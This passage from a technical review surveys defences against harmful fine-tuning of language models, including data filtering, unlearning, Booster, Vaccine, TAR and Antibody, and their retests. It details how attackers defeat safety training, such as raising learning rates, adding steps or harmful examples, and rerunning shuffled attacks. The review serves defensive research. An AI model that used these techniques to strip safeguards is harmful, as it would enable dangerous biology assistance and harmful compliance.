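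The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model themselves. After two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, which is close to guessing. Recently taught facts may be easier to erase, so experiments that use them can make a method look better than it is.

Deeb and Roger also retrained a model defended with Representation Noising (RepNoise). After they searched widely over learning rates and training lengths, its accuracy on questions left out of the retraining matched that of the original model after the same retraining. By this test, RepNoise had not removed the information.

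A model that passes might have lost the information, or it might still have each fact hidden in a separate part of the network, so that recovering some facts doesn't help recover the others. Deeb and Roger built one difficult case, a model that hid some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

Ordinary harmful fine-tuning experiments are a rough version of the same test. In the Booster experiments, 100 harmful examples were enough to make an aligned Llama2-7B comply with many prompts outside the training data. Those examples could hardly have taught the model the content of all its answers, so most of it was probably already in the weights. However, the harmful score doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

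### A model that never learned the subject

Another test is to compare a defended model with one that never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such a model after filtering text about weapons-related biology out of the pretraining data. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. Deeb and Roger (2024) had considered it impractical to filter the data and retrain.

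Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from biology papers. More than 90% of documents are not flagged and pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier determines which of the flagged documents to discard.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The final phase, covering the last 50 billion tokens, included extra scientific and instructional text. The strong filter used only the first stage of filtering and discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase and 9% in the final one. The weak filter added the classifier in the final phase and discarded 5% of the documents there.

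To measure dangerous knowledge, the team used the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the team presented each option to the model separately and counted the one it gave the highest probability as its answer.

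| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice (% correct) | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden (% correct) | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests (%) | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Extra practice on ordinary multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

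The team then trained the models on 305 million tokens of specialist biology papers, the kind of text the filter targets, for about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with the best existing defences. The two strategies differed more clearly after training on unrelated encyclopedia text. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles activations on harmful text, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The encyclopedia text could not have supplied the specialist biology, so the circuit-broken model must have kept that knowledge.

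For refusals, the nearest equivalent is a model with random weights, which has no knowledge. *Representation Noising* includes one as a control. After training on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate in the main tests, the random model had an average harmfulness of 0.86, compared with 0.12 for the RepNoise model. Missing information can't explain that gap, because the random model started with no knowledge. It may only have imitated the style of harmful answers, but RepNoise evidently obstructed even that imitation.

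A model that lacks information can also learn it quickly. In their work on tamper resistance and information content, Rosati and colleagues prove that complete filtering leaves no mutual information between the weights and the excluded data. But filtering does not limit how fast the model could learn such data later, and the permitted data may teach related skills. Rescaling the weights made the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model slower to train on the dangerous subject than the strongly filtered one, so the number of steps an attack takes is poor evidence that information was removed.

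### Probes and changes of settings

Linear probes are a weaker test of whether information has been removed. If a probe can read a fact from a model's activations, the fact is there, but a failed probe is only weak evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on models whose activations an unlearning method has scrambled, although cleverly worded prompts can still extract the knowledge. The RepNoise probes also tested only recognition of harmful text.

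Changing only the training settings, or rescaling the weights without changing the outputs, adds no information to a model. If such a change undoes a defence, that suggests the defence was obstructing training rather than removing information. In their work on SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues rescaled several models that other researchers had defended. Before rescaling, a RepNoise model had not reached 60% on WMDP's biology questions after 510 training steps. After rescaling, it reached 60% in 26 steps. An undefended model took 100 steps before rescaling and 20 afterwards, so most of the defence's advantage had disappeared.

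The Deep Ignorance models show a flaw in this test. Rosati and colleagues trained the strongly filtered model on 1,020 WMDP questions and tested it on 255 others. At one learning rate, it also failed to reach 60% in 510 steps, but with different batch settings it passed 60% in about 200. Before any attack, even the unfiltered model had scored only 53% on the full set of questions, so the attack must have taught the filtered model something new. The training questions may have helped it answer the test questions, because some WMDP questions rely on the same facts, according to Deeb and Roger, and O'Brien and colleagues found that about a third can be answered without reading the question. An attack that succeeds after a change of settings is therefore good evidence of obstruction only when its training data contains neither the answers nor such shortcuts. This limitation also weakens the RepNoise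 result.

### Where each method belongs

Two other approaches work during pretraining. *Knowledge localization* confines dangerous knowledge to particular weights, which the developer then deletes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents it as an answer to the difficulty of labelling dangerous text at scale, and cites a version that worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful samples. *DETER* (2026) makes the model harder to train on a dangerous subject by periodically updating the weights to suppress that subject, using the text that a filter would discard. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents full of false biology as well as filtering, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

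| Method | Strategy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Removal | The model never trains on most of the dangerous text |
| Knowledge localization | Removal | The developer deletes the weights that hold the knowledge |
| Representation Noising | Mixed | It aims to erase information, but the tests point to obstruction |
| TAR | Mixed | It suppresses knowledge first, then trains the model so that relearning fails |
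| *DETER* | Mixed | It limits what the model learns and makes later learning harder |
| Booster, Antibody, BECON | Obstruction | They reduce what each harmful training step achieves |
| Condition-number immunization, SpecDef | Obstruction | They change the curvature of the loss |
| CTRAP, SEAM, SDD | Obstruction | They make harmful training damage the model |
| AntiDote, PATCHER | Obstruction | They train the model to stay safe under simulated attacks |
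| Vaccine, T-Vaccine, LoX | Obstruction | They make safe answers harder to dislodge |
| VAA, Pharmacist, CTRL | Obstruction | They select, reweight or rewrite training data to make safe behaviour last |

Vaccine, LoX and the methods that change the training data fit only loosely under obstruction, because they don't act on harmful training directly. They still belong there since the harmful information stays in the model and the attacker needs more training to bring it out.

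### The argument for removal

The argument for removal rests on several premises. The best supported is that ordinary safety training hides harmful abilities without erasing them. Deeb and Roger's results support a similar conclusion about most unlearning.

The argument also depends on missing knowledge costing much more to supply than hidden knowledge costs to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck, noting that creating the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000. Computing power is a smaller expense, since the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

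But an attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the model. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool could make up for what they lack. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the passage this way, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The team adds that someone who can already find the right document may gain little from the model.

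Removing information also assumes that harm depends on knowledge, which is a poor assumption for harmful fine-tuning because refusal is a behaviour. Making a pathogen requires precise facts that appear in few documents, but writing an insult requires almost none. For harms like insults, an attacker only has to teach the model to comply, and a few examples can be enough.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two models that another group had trained, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it complied more often than the unfiltered one when the prompt included example answers. The team hypothesizes that filtering can durably block knowledge but not propensities, such as a willingness to comply. The models had only 1.7 billion weights, so the evidence is limited. Still, many of the BeaverTails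 questions that researchers use to calculate harmful scores probably require little specialist knowledge, so removing information can't do much to stop a model from answering them.

Removing harmful information must also leave useful knowledge intact. General test scores in *Deep Ignorance* barely changed, but such tests can miss a loss of knowledge in a narrow area. WMDP's biology questions cover viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy, so a model that scores lower on them is less useful to some legitimate researchers. The filter's term list included "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", and in one evaluation fewer than half of the documents the list flagged were about the targeted subjects.

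*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering data more precisely, by individual token, because harmless documents often contain a few unwanted tokens. According to *DETER*, this improves the trade-off between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping other knowledge, and the benefit grows with scale.

Even with better filters, a model can deduce some facts from others. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that making a model truly forget one family relationship could mean erasing more than ten facts. None of the four methods tested did this thoroughly while keeping accuracy high. A provider that hosts its model could also limit how much legitimate users lose. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a database of the missing material when it serves trusted users.

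In later tests, researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that unlearning methods appeared to have removed, so developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge may have to plan for that before pretraining.

### What obstruction can do

Obstructing training avoids most of these drawbacks. The developer doesn't have to decide which facts are too dangerous to keep, and a security company or a hospital gets a model that retains knowledge of its field. Developers can also apply it to an existing model. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* needed about five days of training on 128 high-end GPUs, whereas using Booster to align a model of similar size takes a few hours.

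Obstructing training can also protect a model's refusals. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines resistance to cover both attacks that strip away a model's safeguards and attacks that teach it a new harmful task. Removing information mainly helps against the second kind, but a fine-tuning service has to worry at least as much about the first.

How much the remaining information matters depends on what the attacker can do. If a provider stops every fine-tuning job before the defence fails, the customer never recovers the information, so it makes no practical difference that the model still has it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep training or edit the model, so for open models obstruction mostly delays the attacker.

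A developer can also combine the two strategies. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models became more resistant to prompts containing example answers and to direct manipulation of their activations. In Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef experiments, a smaller multiplier was enough to stop relearning if an unlearning method had suppressed the knowledge first.

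## Dependence on training settings that the provider fixes

Most methods that obstruct training only delay the loss of safety, so their results depend on the learning rate and how long the provider trains the model on the customer's data. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.00001 in their main tests of Vaccine and Booster, and a fixed number of epochs for each task. Liu and colleagues tested T-Vaccine at the same learning rate, using a batch size of 10 and training for 20 epochs, as in the Booster tests. Modest changes to these settings can remove most of the protection.

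### How far the weights can move

These experiments use a version of the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical recent size. A weight therefore moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, or by less if its gradient keeps changing direction. After $T$ steps it has moved by roughly

$$|w_T - w_0| \lesssim \eta T$$

Over Booster's default 2,000 steps, each trained weight can move by about 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the limit is 0.2.

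| Experiment | Learning rate | Steps | Limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, SST2 | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Vaccine, SST2 | 0.00001 | 4,000 | 0.04 |
| Booster, AlpacaEval | 0.00001 | 7,000 | 0.07 |
| Booster, SST2, at a tenfold rate | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Vaccine, GSM8K | 0.00001 | 40,000 or 50,000 | 0.4 or 0.5 |

(The Vaccine paper gives two sizes for its GSM8K dataset. Its learning rate also rises at the start of training and then falls towards zero, which halves the limits for Vaccine.)

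Fine-tuning changes only the two thin matrices in a LoRA adaptor. If both matrices move ten times as far, their product can move much more than ten times as far, so a higher learning rate may do more damage than the results in the table would imply.

Adam also complicates the argument for Booster, which makes the gradients on harmful data smaller. If every gradient in a fine-tuning job shrank to a quarter of its size, Adam would still take steps of the same length. The harmful examples lose influence mainly when the job also includes harmless examples with larger gradients. This may be why Booster protected Llama2-7B well against mixed data in Yi and colleagues' tests but did worse than ordinary alignment when all 500 examples were harmful.

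### Higher learning rates

*Representation Noising* tested Vaccine at three to eight times its usual learning rate. The table shows the average harmfulness of Llama2-7B-chat's answers after training on harmful data alone.

| Learning rate | Harmful examples | Undefended | Vaccine, $\rho = 1$ | Vaccine, $\rho = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.00003 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
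| 0.00006 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.00006 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Vaccine helped only against the mildest attack. Either doubling the learning rate or using ten times as many examples cancelled the benefit. However, a customer who uploads only harmful data is the hardest case for Vaccine, and screening would probably catch that data.

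*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison for a hosted service. This is not the group behind SEAM, and Huang is also the lead author of Vaccine and Booster. The setup closely matches the Booster experiments, with the same model, 1,000 customer examples, 20 epochs and a batch size of 10, but the learning rate is doubled to 0.00002. The table shows harmful scores on GSM8K from both papers.

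| Harmful ratio | Ordinary alignment, 0.00001 | Vaccine | Booster | Ordinary alignment, 0.00002 | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.8 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 27.5 | 15.6 | 21.0 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 45.8 | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| 15% | 32.4 | 18.4 | 11.4 | 56.2 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 24.6 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 69.3 |

At a harmful ratio of 10%, Booster lowered the score by 59% at the original rate but by only 8% at twice that rate. At the two highest ratios it did slightly worse than ordinary alignment. Vaccine kept more of its advantage on this task but not on SST2, where it lowered the score only from 55.5 to 53.8 at the higher rate.

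The learning rate is the most likely reason for Booster's decline. Wang and colleagues also gave Booster 1,000 harmful examples during alignment instead of 5,000, but it had worked well with as few as 50. But part of the difference between the papers must come from something else, perhaps variation between runs. On Qwen2-7B, the ordinarily aligned model scored 37.9 at the lower rate and only 12.5 at the higher one, although a stronger attack should raise the score.

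### More steps

Even when a provider fixes the number of epochs, a larger dataset makes the job longer because each epoch takes more steps. In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the size of the customer's dataset while keeping the share of harmful examples at 10%.

| Customer's examples | Steps | SST2 harmful score, ordinary alignment | SST2 harmful score, Booster | GSM8K harmful score, Booster | GSM8K accuracy, Booster |
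|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 13.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 18.1 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 | 38.5 | 21.3 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 50.9 | | |

Booster delayed the loss of safety in these tests. On SST2, the Booster model took about 4,000 steps to reach the score the ordinary model had after 2,000, though the larger datasets also contained more harmful examples.

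Doubling the learning rate and doubling the number of steps each raise the limit on how far the weights can move from 0.02 to 0.04. The two changes did similar damage to Booster on GSM8K, with harmful scores of 42.3 and 38.5 respectively, but on SST2 the scores were 49.5 and 33.6. The product of learning rate and steps is therefore only a rough guide to the strength of an attack.

Wang and colleagues also plotted harmful loss and harmful score during training for Vaccine, Representation Noising and ordinary alignment. The three models started with different harmful losses, but as training went on, all their losses fell and their harmful scores rose. The scores rose more slowly for the two defended models. Wang and colleagues call such defences fragile and conclude that the alignment stage is probably not the best place to counter harmful fine-tuning.

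### Is there a setting that teaches the task but not the harm?

The least favorable evidence for Vaccine is in *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method for repairing models after fine-tuning. (Sanyal and colleagues' AntiDote, which uses a hypernetwork, is a different method.) *Antidote* trained models on 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, for 20 epochs. The table shows the paper's results for Llama2-7B on GSM8K.

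| Learning rate | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Lisa | Accuracy, ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.000001 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.00001 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 13.6 |
| 0.0001 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 73.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 21.9 |
| 0.001 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 23.3 | 25.8 | 24.7 |

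Vaccine's lead over ordinary alignment shrank from 6.3 points at the lowest learning rate to 0.7 at 0.00001, the rate at which the models first learned the task well. Over that range, the Vaccine model's harmful score rose by 32.9 points and its accuracy by 23.7. At the rate in between, 59% of the rise in harmful score had already occurred, but only 38% of the gain in accuracy. No learning rate in this test produced a model that was both good at mathematics and reasonably safe. Lisa had the same problem, because its harmful score stayed low only while its accuracy was also low.

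The test was unfavourable to every defence. The models had been trained on BeaverTails answers marked safe, rather than on consistent refusals, so they gave unsafe answers to about half of the prompts even after fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. The customer's data contained 1,000 harmful examples, ten times as many as in Booster's default test. The experiments also did not include Booster.

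Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues also varied the number of epochs. At a learning rate of 0.0001, one epoch on the 5,000 examples raised the harmful score to 76.5 with ordinary alignment and 75.8 with Vaccine. Further training for up to 40 epochs left both scores between about 78 and 82. The defence had evidently failed by the end of the first epoch, so the results show little about when a defence fails.

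### Capping the training

A provider that runs the training can answer these objections by limiting it. Weak resistance is then enough if training stops before the model becomes too harmful. When 10% of the data was harmful, the Booster model's harmful score passed 10 between 2,000 and 3,000 steps on both SST2 and GSM8K. If 10 is the highest acceptable score, a limit of 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would have been enough. The same limit would have failed when 20% of the data was harmful, because Booster scored 25.5 on SST2 after 2,000 steps, so the provider would still need to screen the data.

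The provider has to limit both the learning rate and the total number of steps, because if it limits only epochs, customers can get more training by uploading more examples. If customers can fine-tune a model more than once, the provider also has to add up the steps from all their jobs.

Customers would lose little accuracy from a limit on the learning rate, at least on the tasks researchers have tested. When the rate doubled between the Booster and Panacea experiments, GSM8K accuracy went from 16.1% to 16.2% for the ordinarily aligned model and from 18.1% to 17.6% for Booster. In results from Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, accuracy stops improving at a rate of about 0.00001, although they argue that good accuracy requires a sufficiently high rate.

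A limit on steps could reduce accuracy more. Booster's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 18.1% to 21.3% when the dataset and the number of steps doubled. In the Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on GSM8K because the training loss took that long to approach zero. However, a low training loss is not the customer's goal, and Booster's accuracy gain may come from the extra examples rather than the extra steps. In the *Antidote* tests, the ordinarily aligned model reached 25.8% on GSM8K after 5 epochs and only 21.9% after 20, though at a much higher learning rate. For customers with large datasets, a provider might therefore get better results by making fewer passes through the data. None of these papers tested Booster that way. They also used fairly simple tasks, and teaching a model a new language might require much more training than classifying film reviews.

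Commercial services have given customers more control over training than the experiments assume. In 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning interface let customers set the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. Google's Vertex AI let customers tuning Gemini models set the number of epochs, a learning-rate multiplier and the adaptor size. A provider can offer such options within a safe range, but it would first have to measure how its defence performs at the top of that range.

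Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, gives customers much more control. The customer writes the training loop and chooses the learning rate, the loss and the number of updates, while the service calculates gradients and updates the weights on request. The company still runs the computers and could refuse some requests, but strict limits would remove much of the reason to use the service. For a defence that only slows training, a Tinker customer is closer to someone who has downloaded the weights than to a customer in the Booster experiments.

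### Adding protection during or after the customer's training

The provider can also combine an alignment-stage defence with one applied during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues tried this by combining Booster with Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and training on alignment data, with a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far after each switch. The table shows averages over four harmful ratios from 5% to 20%, for Llama2-7B on GSM8K.

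| | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Booster | 11.5 | 18.1 |
| Booster and Lisa | 1.9 | 13.8 |

The combination was much safer than either method alone, but its accuracy was more than four points lower than Booster's. It also remained safer than Booster in longer jobs. With 2,000 customer examples, its harmful score was 2.0, compared with 38.5 for Booster, though its accuracy was lower, at 16.1% compared with 21.3%. The loss of accuracy may be specific to Llama2-7B. On Gemma2-9B the combination was more accurate than Booster, at 61.1% compared with 58.4%, and on Qwen2-7B its accuracy was less than a point lower.

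All of these tests used a learning rate of 0.00001. The combination might also fail at 0.0001, since Lisa's harmful score reached 73.2 at that rate in the *Antidote* experiments.

*Antidote* and *Panacea* both propose repairing the model after the customer fine-tunes it, on the theory that a repair should work regardless of how the damage occurred. Antidote scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its inputs on harmful data, then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. On GSM8K, its harmful score stayed between 61.8 and 68.8 at every learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.001, so the result was steady but the model was still very unsafe. At a rate of 0.0001, the repair also cut accuracy from 21.9% to 16.1%. Aligning the model with Vaccine beforehand lowered Antidote's average harmful score on SST2 from 63.4 to 61.0 without reducing accuracy, but a gain this small could be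 due to chance.

Panacea does most of its work during the customer's training. If $g$ is the loss on the customer's data and $h$ the harmful loss, it looks for weights that solve

$$\max_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \lambda \left[ h(w + \epsilon) - h(w) \right] - g(w)$$

Panacea trains the model toward weights that fit the customer's data and lie near a point where the harmful loss is much higher. When training ends, the provider adds a perturbation $\epsilon$ to the weights to move the model to that point. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, this cut the harmful score from 44.3 to 20.1 and raised accuracy from 16.0% to 16.7%. Panacea beat Vaccine and Booster at the higher learning rate, but it lengthened each fine-tuning job from 0.17 to 0.42 hours, and the provider must spend that extra time for every customer.

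Antibody, for which Nguyen and colleagues developed the adaptive version of Booster's regularizer, has a second part that acts during the customer's training. It uses the aligned model to judge which examples look harmful. For a prompt $x_i$ with the customer's answer $y_i$, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a standard refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$, and turns the comparison into a weight $q_i$ for the example:

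$$r_i = \ln \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{p(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x_i)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{r_i/u}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/u}}$$

The sum runs over the batch, and $u$ sets how sharply the weights differ. For example, suppose a batch has three harmless examples with $r = 2$ and one harmful example with $r = -2$. If $u = 1$, the harmful example gets 0.6% of the total weight instead of the 25% it would get with equal weights. As the model learns the customer's task, the harmless answers become more likely and the gap widens.

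This works only while the model is still more likely to refuse harmful prompts than to comply. If it drifts away from refusing, harmful examples gain weight and speed up the drift. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a term during alignment that trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. The table shows what each part contributed for Llama2-7B on GSM8K with 20% harmful data.

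| | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive flattening of the harmful loss | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Flattening and weighted training | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Full Antibody, with the refusal term | 1.2 | 15.1 |

Standard Booster scored 9.1 in the same setting with an accuracy of 16.3%, so the adaptive flattening did not improve results on this task, and the gain came from the rest of the method. Full Antibody also scored 1.5 on SST2 and 1.2 on AG News. On Gemma2-9B it scored 0.9, compared with 22.1 for Booster.

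Antibody was also less sensitive than Booster to the training settings. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the customer's training from 10 to 100 epochs, Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10 while Booster's rose steeply. Booster's score also rose quickly with the learning rate, whereas Antibody's rose substantially only at 0.0001, ten times the usual rate. A provider using Antibody therefore has much more room to set a practical limit.

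Antibody still had a harmful score of 24.2 after 100 epochs on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, even though that dataset is smaller than the GSM8K one. This suggests that Booster's poor results on AlpacaEval come partly from the task and not only from the long training. The Panacea experiments support this, since Booster lowered the score on AlpacaEval by only 1.2 points after 20 epochs. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Lisa alone had a harmful score of 11.4 on this task, with almost the same accuracy as Antibody. Huang and colleagues tested Booster with Lisa only on GSM8K, so it is unknown whether the combination would do better than Lisa alone on open-ended instructions.

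## Results under stronger attacks

A provider can cap the learning rate and the number of steps, but an attack can become stronger in other ways. A customer's dataset can be larger or more harmful than the defender expected, or contain a different kind of harm. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also rerun an attack until it works, use other training software, or edit the model first.

### More data and more harmful data

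In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 500 to 2,500 SST2 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The table shows the harmful scores for each defence. Lisa is the only one that acts during the customer's training.

| Customer's examples | Ordinary alignment | Representation Noising | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
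| 1,000 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 33.5 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 51.5 | 50.9 |

Vaccine cut the harmful score by two-thirds with 500 examples but made almost no difference with 2,500. Booster cut the score by about a third with 2,500 examples, but the model gave unsafe answers to half of the test prompts. Every model still classified more than 91% of the film reviews correctly.

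In tests at different harmful ratios, doubling the number of harmful examples did more damage than doubling the number of steps. Booster's score rose from 8.3 with 100 harmful examples and 2,000 steps to 25.5 with 200 examples and the same number of steps, then to 33.6 with 200 examples and 4,000 steps. Vaccine scored 28.3, 55.2 and 66.7 in the same three settings.

With only 500 alignment examples instead of 5,000, Booster's score after the largest job was 71.8, or 68.7 in combination with Vaccine.

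Nguyen and colleagues raised the harmful ratio while keeping the customer's GSM8K dataset at 1,000 examples. They averaged the harmful scores over three runs.

| Harmful ratio | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.7 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 19.1 | 19.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 23.9 | 23.6 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
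| 25% | 27.9 | 29.3 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 1.3 |

Vaccine stopped helping at a ratio of about 15%. Booster cut the score by 84% at a ratio of 5% and by 52% at 25%. Lisa was safer than Booster from 15% upwards, but it averaged 9.4% accuracy on the mathematics problems across all the ratios, compared with Booster's 16.2%. Antibody barely changed, probably because it also gives less weight to harmful examples during the customer's training.

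### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested the published models for Representation Noising and TAR, mostly using attacks that the original papers claimed these defences could withstand. It found that whether a defence appeared to work could depend solely on how the training examples were shuffled. Training software usually shuffles them, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

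The original code for Representation Noising didn't shuffle the data, so every attack used the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of those runs. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. *Representation Noising* had reported that the defence was sensitive to the random seed used to build it, but in these runs only the attacker's seed changed.

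TAR's results varied in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had described it as the first method to remain robust under such rigorous testing, and an early version of their paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues repeated three of that paper's attacks on the biology safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the dangerous biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

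The worst run matters because an attacker can try again, and an average over runs would hide that risk. If a hypothetical defence stops four attempts out of five, someone who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.8^5$), and someone who makes ten has an 89% chance. A fine-tuning service would have a similar problem even if no customer tried twice, because one in five jobs with equally harmful data would produce an unsafe model.

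The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues used a standard training library instead of each team's own code. The model defended with Representation Noising became as harmful as the undefended model. Against TAR, changing only the learning-rate schedule made an unreliable attack succeed consistently.

Qi and colleagues traced TAR's remaining resistance to the first few steps of training, when the gradients were so large that the updates seemed to damage the model. SpecDef deliberately relies on a similar effect, but TAR was meant to suppress knowledge, and the retest suggests that much of it remained. Training the model on material that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored most of its accuracy on the dangerous questions. By Deeb and Roger's reasoning about removal, the answers were probably still in the weights.

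### Failures that the original tests missed

Even without further training, one version of the TAR model could answer more dangerous biology questions than the standard test showed. It got about 25% right on that test, which is no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers, accuracy rose above 45%.

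Tamirisa and colleagues then found that the harmless data for the first version contained a lot of biology, so they released a second version. The new version didn't have this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also did much worse than the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct on other tests.

| | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
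|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, %) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, %) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval, %) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI, %) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Testing only general knowledge would have missed most of this damage. The last row also shows that a safeguard for one subject can weaken a model's refusals on other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its earlier safety training.

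They do not conclude that such defences are useless. They recommend that developers state which changes to a model a defence should withstand, then search thoroughly for attacks within those limits. They compare this to rating a safe, which might be certified to take an expert with common burglary tools at least 15 minutes to open. They also distinguish accidental loss of safety from deliberate attacks. A defence that fails against a determined attacker could still help an ordinary user who trains on harmless data.

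### Attacks that the defender did not simulate

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* tested how far protection depends on the attack a defender simulates. Li and colleagues examined four methods, varying the attacker's data, training settings or starting weights. Most of their evidence comes from image models, and they tested only one of the methods on language models.

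Two of the methods, IMMA and MIMA, make it harder to train an image generator to imitate particular artists. The third is the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues, which Li and colleagues tested on image classifiers. The fourth, CLAMP, works on image generators, classifiers and language models.

CLAMP aims to make long harmful training contractive, which means that each repetition brings different starting points closer together, so successive steps shrink. For example, if the first step had length 1 and each later step were half as long as the one before, the total movement could never exceed 2. An ordinary attack, by contrast, can keep moving the weights towards a harmful solution. CLAMP's protection is meant to last for thousands of steps.

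Li and colleagues measured protection as the percentage by which immunization reduced the attacker's result. If $U(w)$ is performance on the unwanted task after training from weights $w$, then

$$\text{protection} = 100 \times \frac{U(w_0) - U(w_0^*)}{U(w_0)}$$

where $w_0$ is the undefended model and $w_0^*$ the immunized one. If the undefended model reached a similarity of 0.8 to the artist's style and the immunized one reached 0.6, protection would be 25. Zero means that immunization made no difference, and a negative number means that it helped the attacker.

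The table shows this measure for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, averaged over five artists.

| Change from the simulated attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
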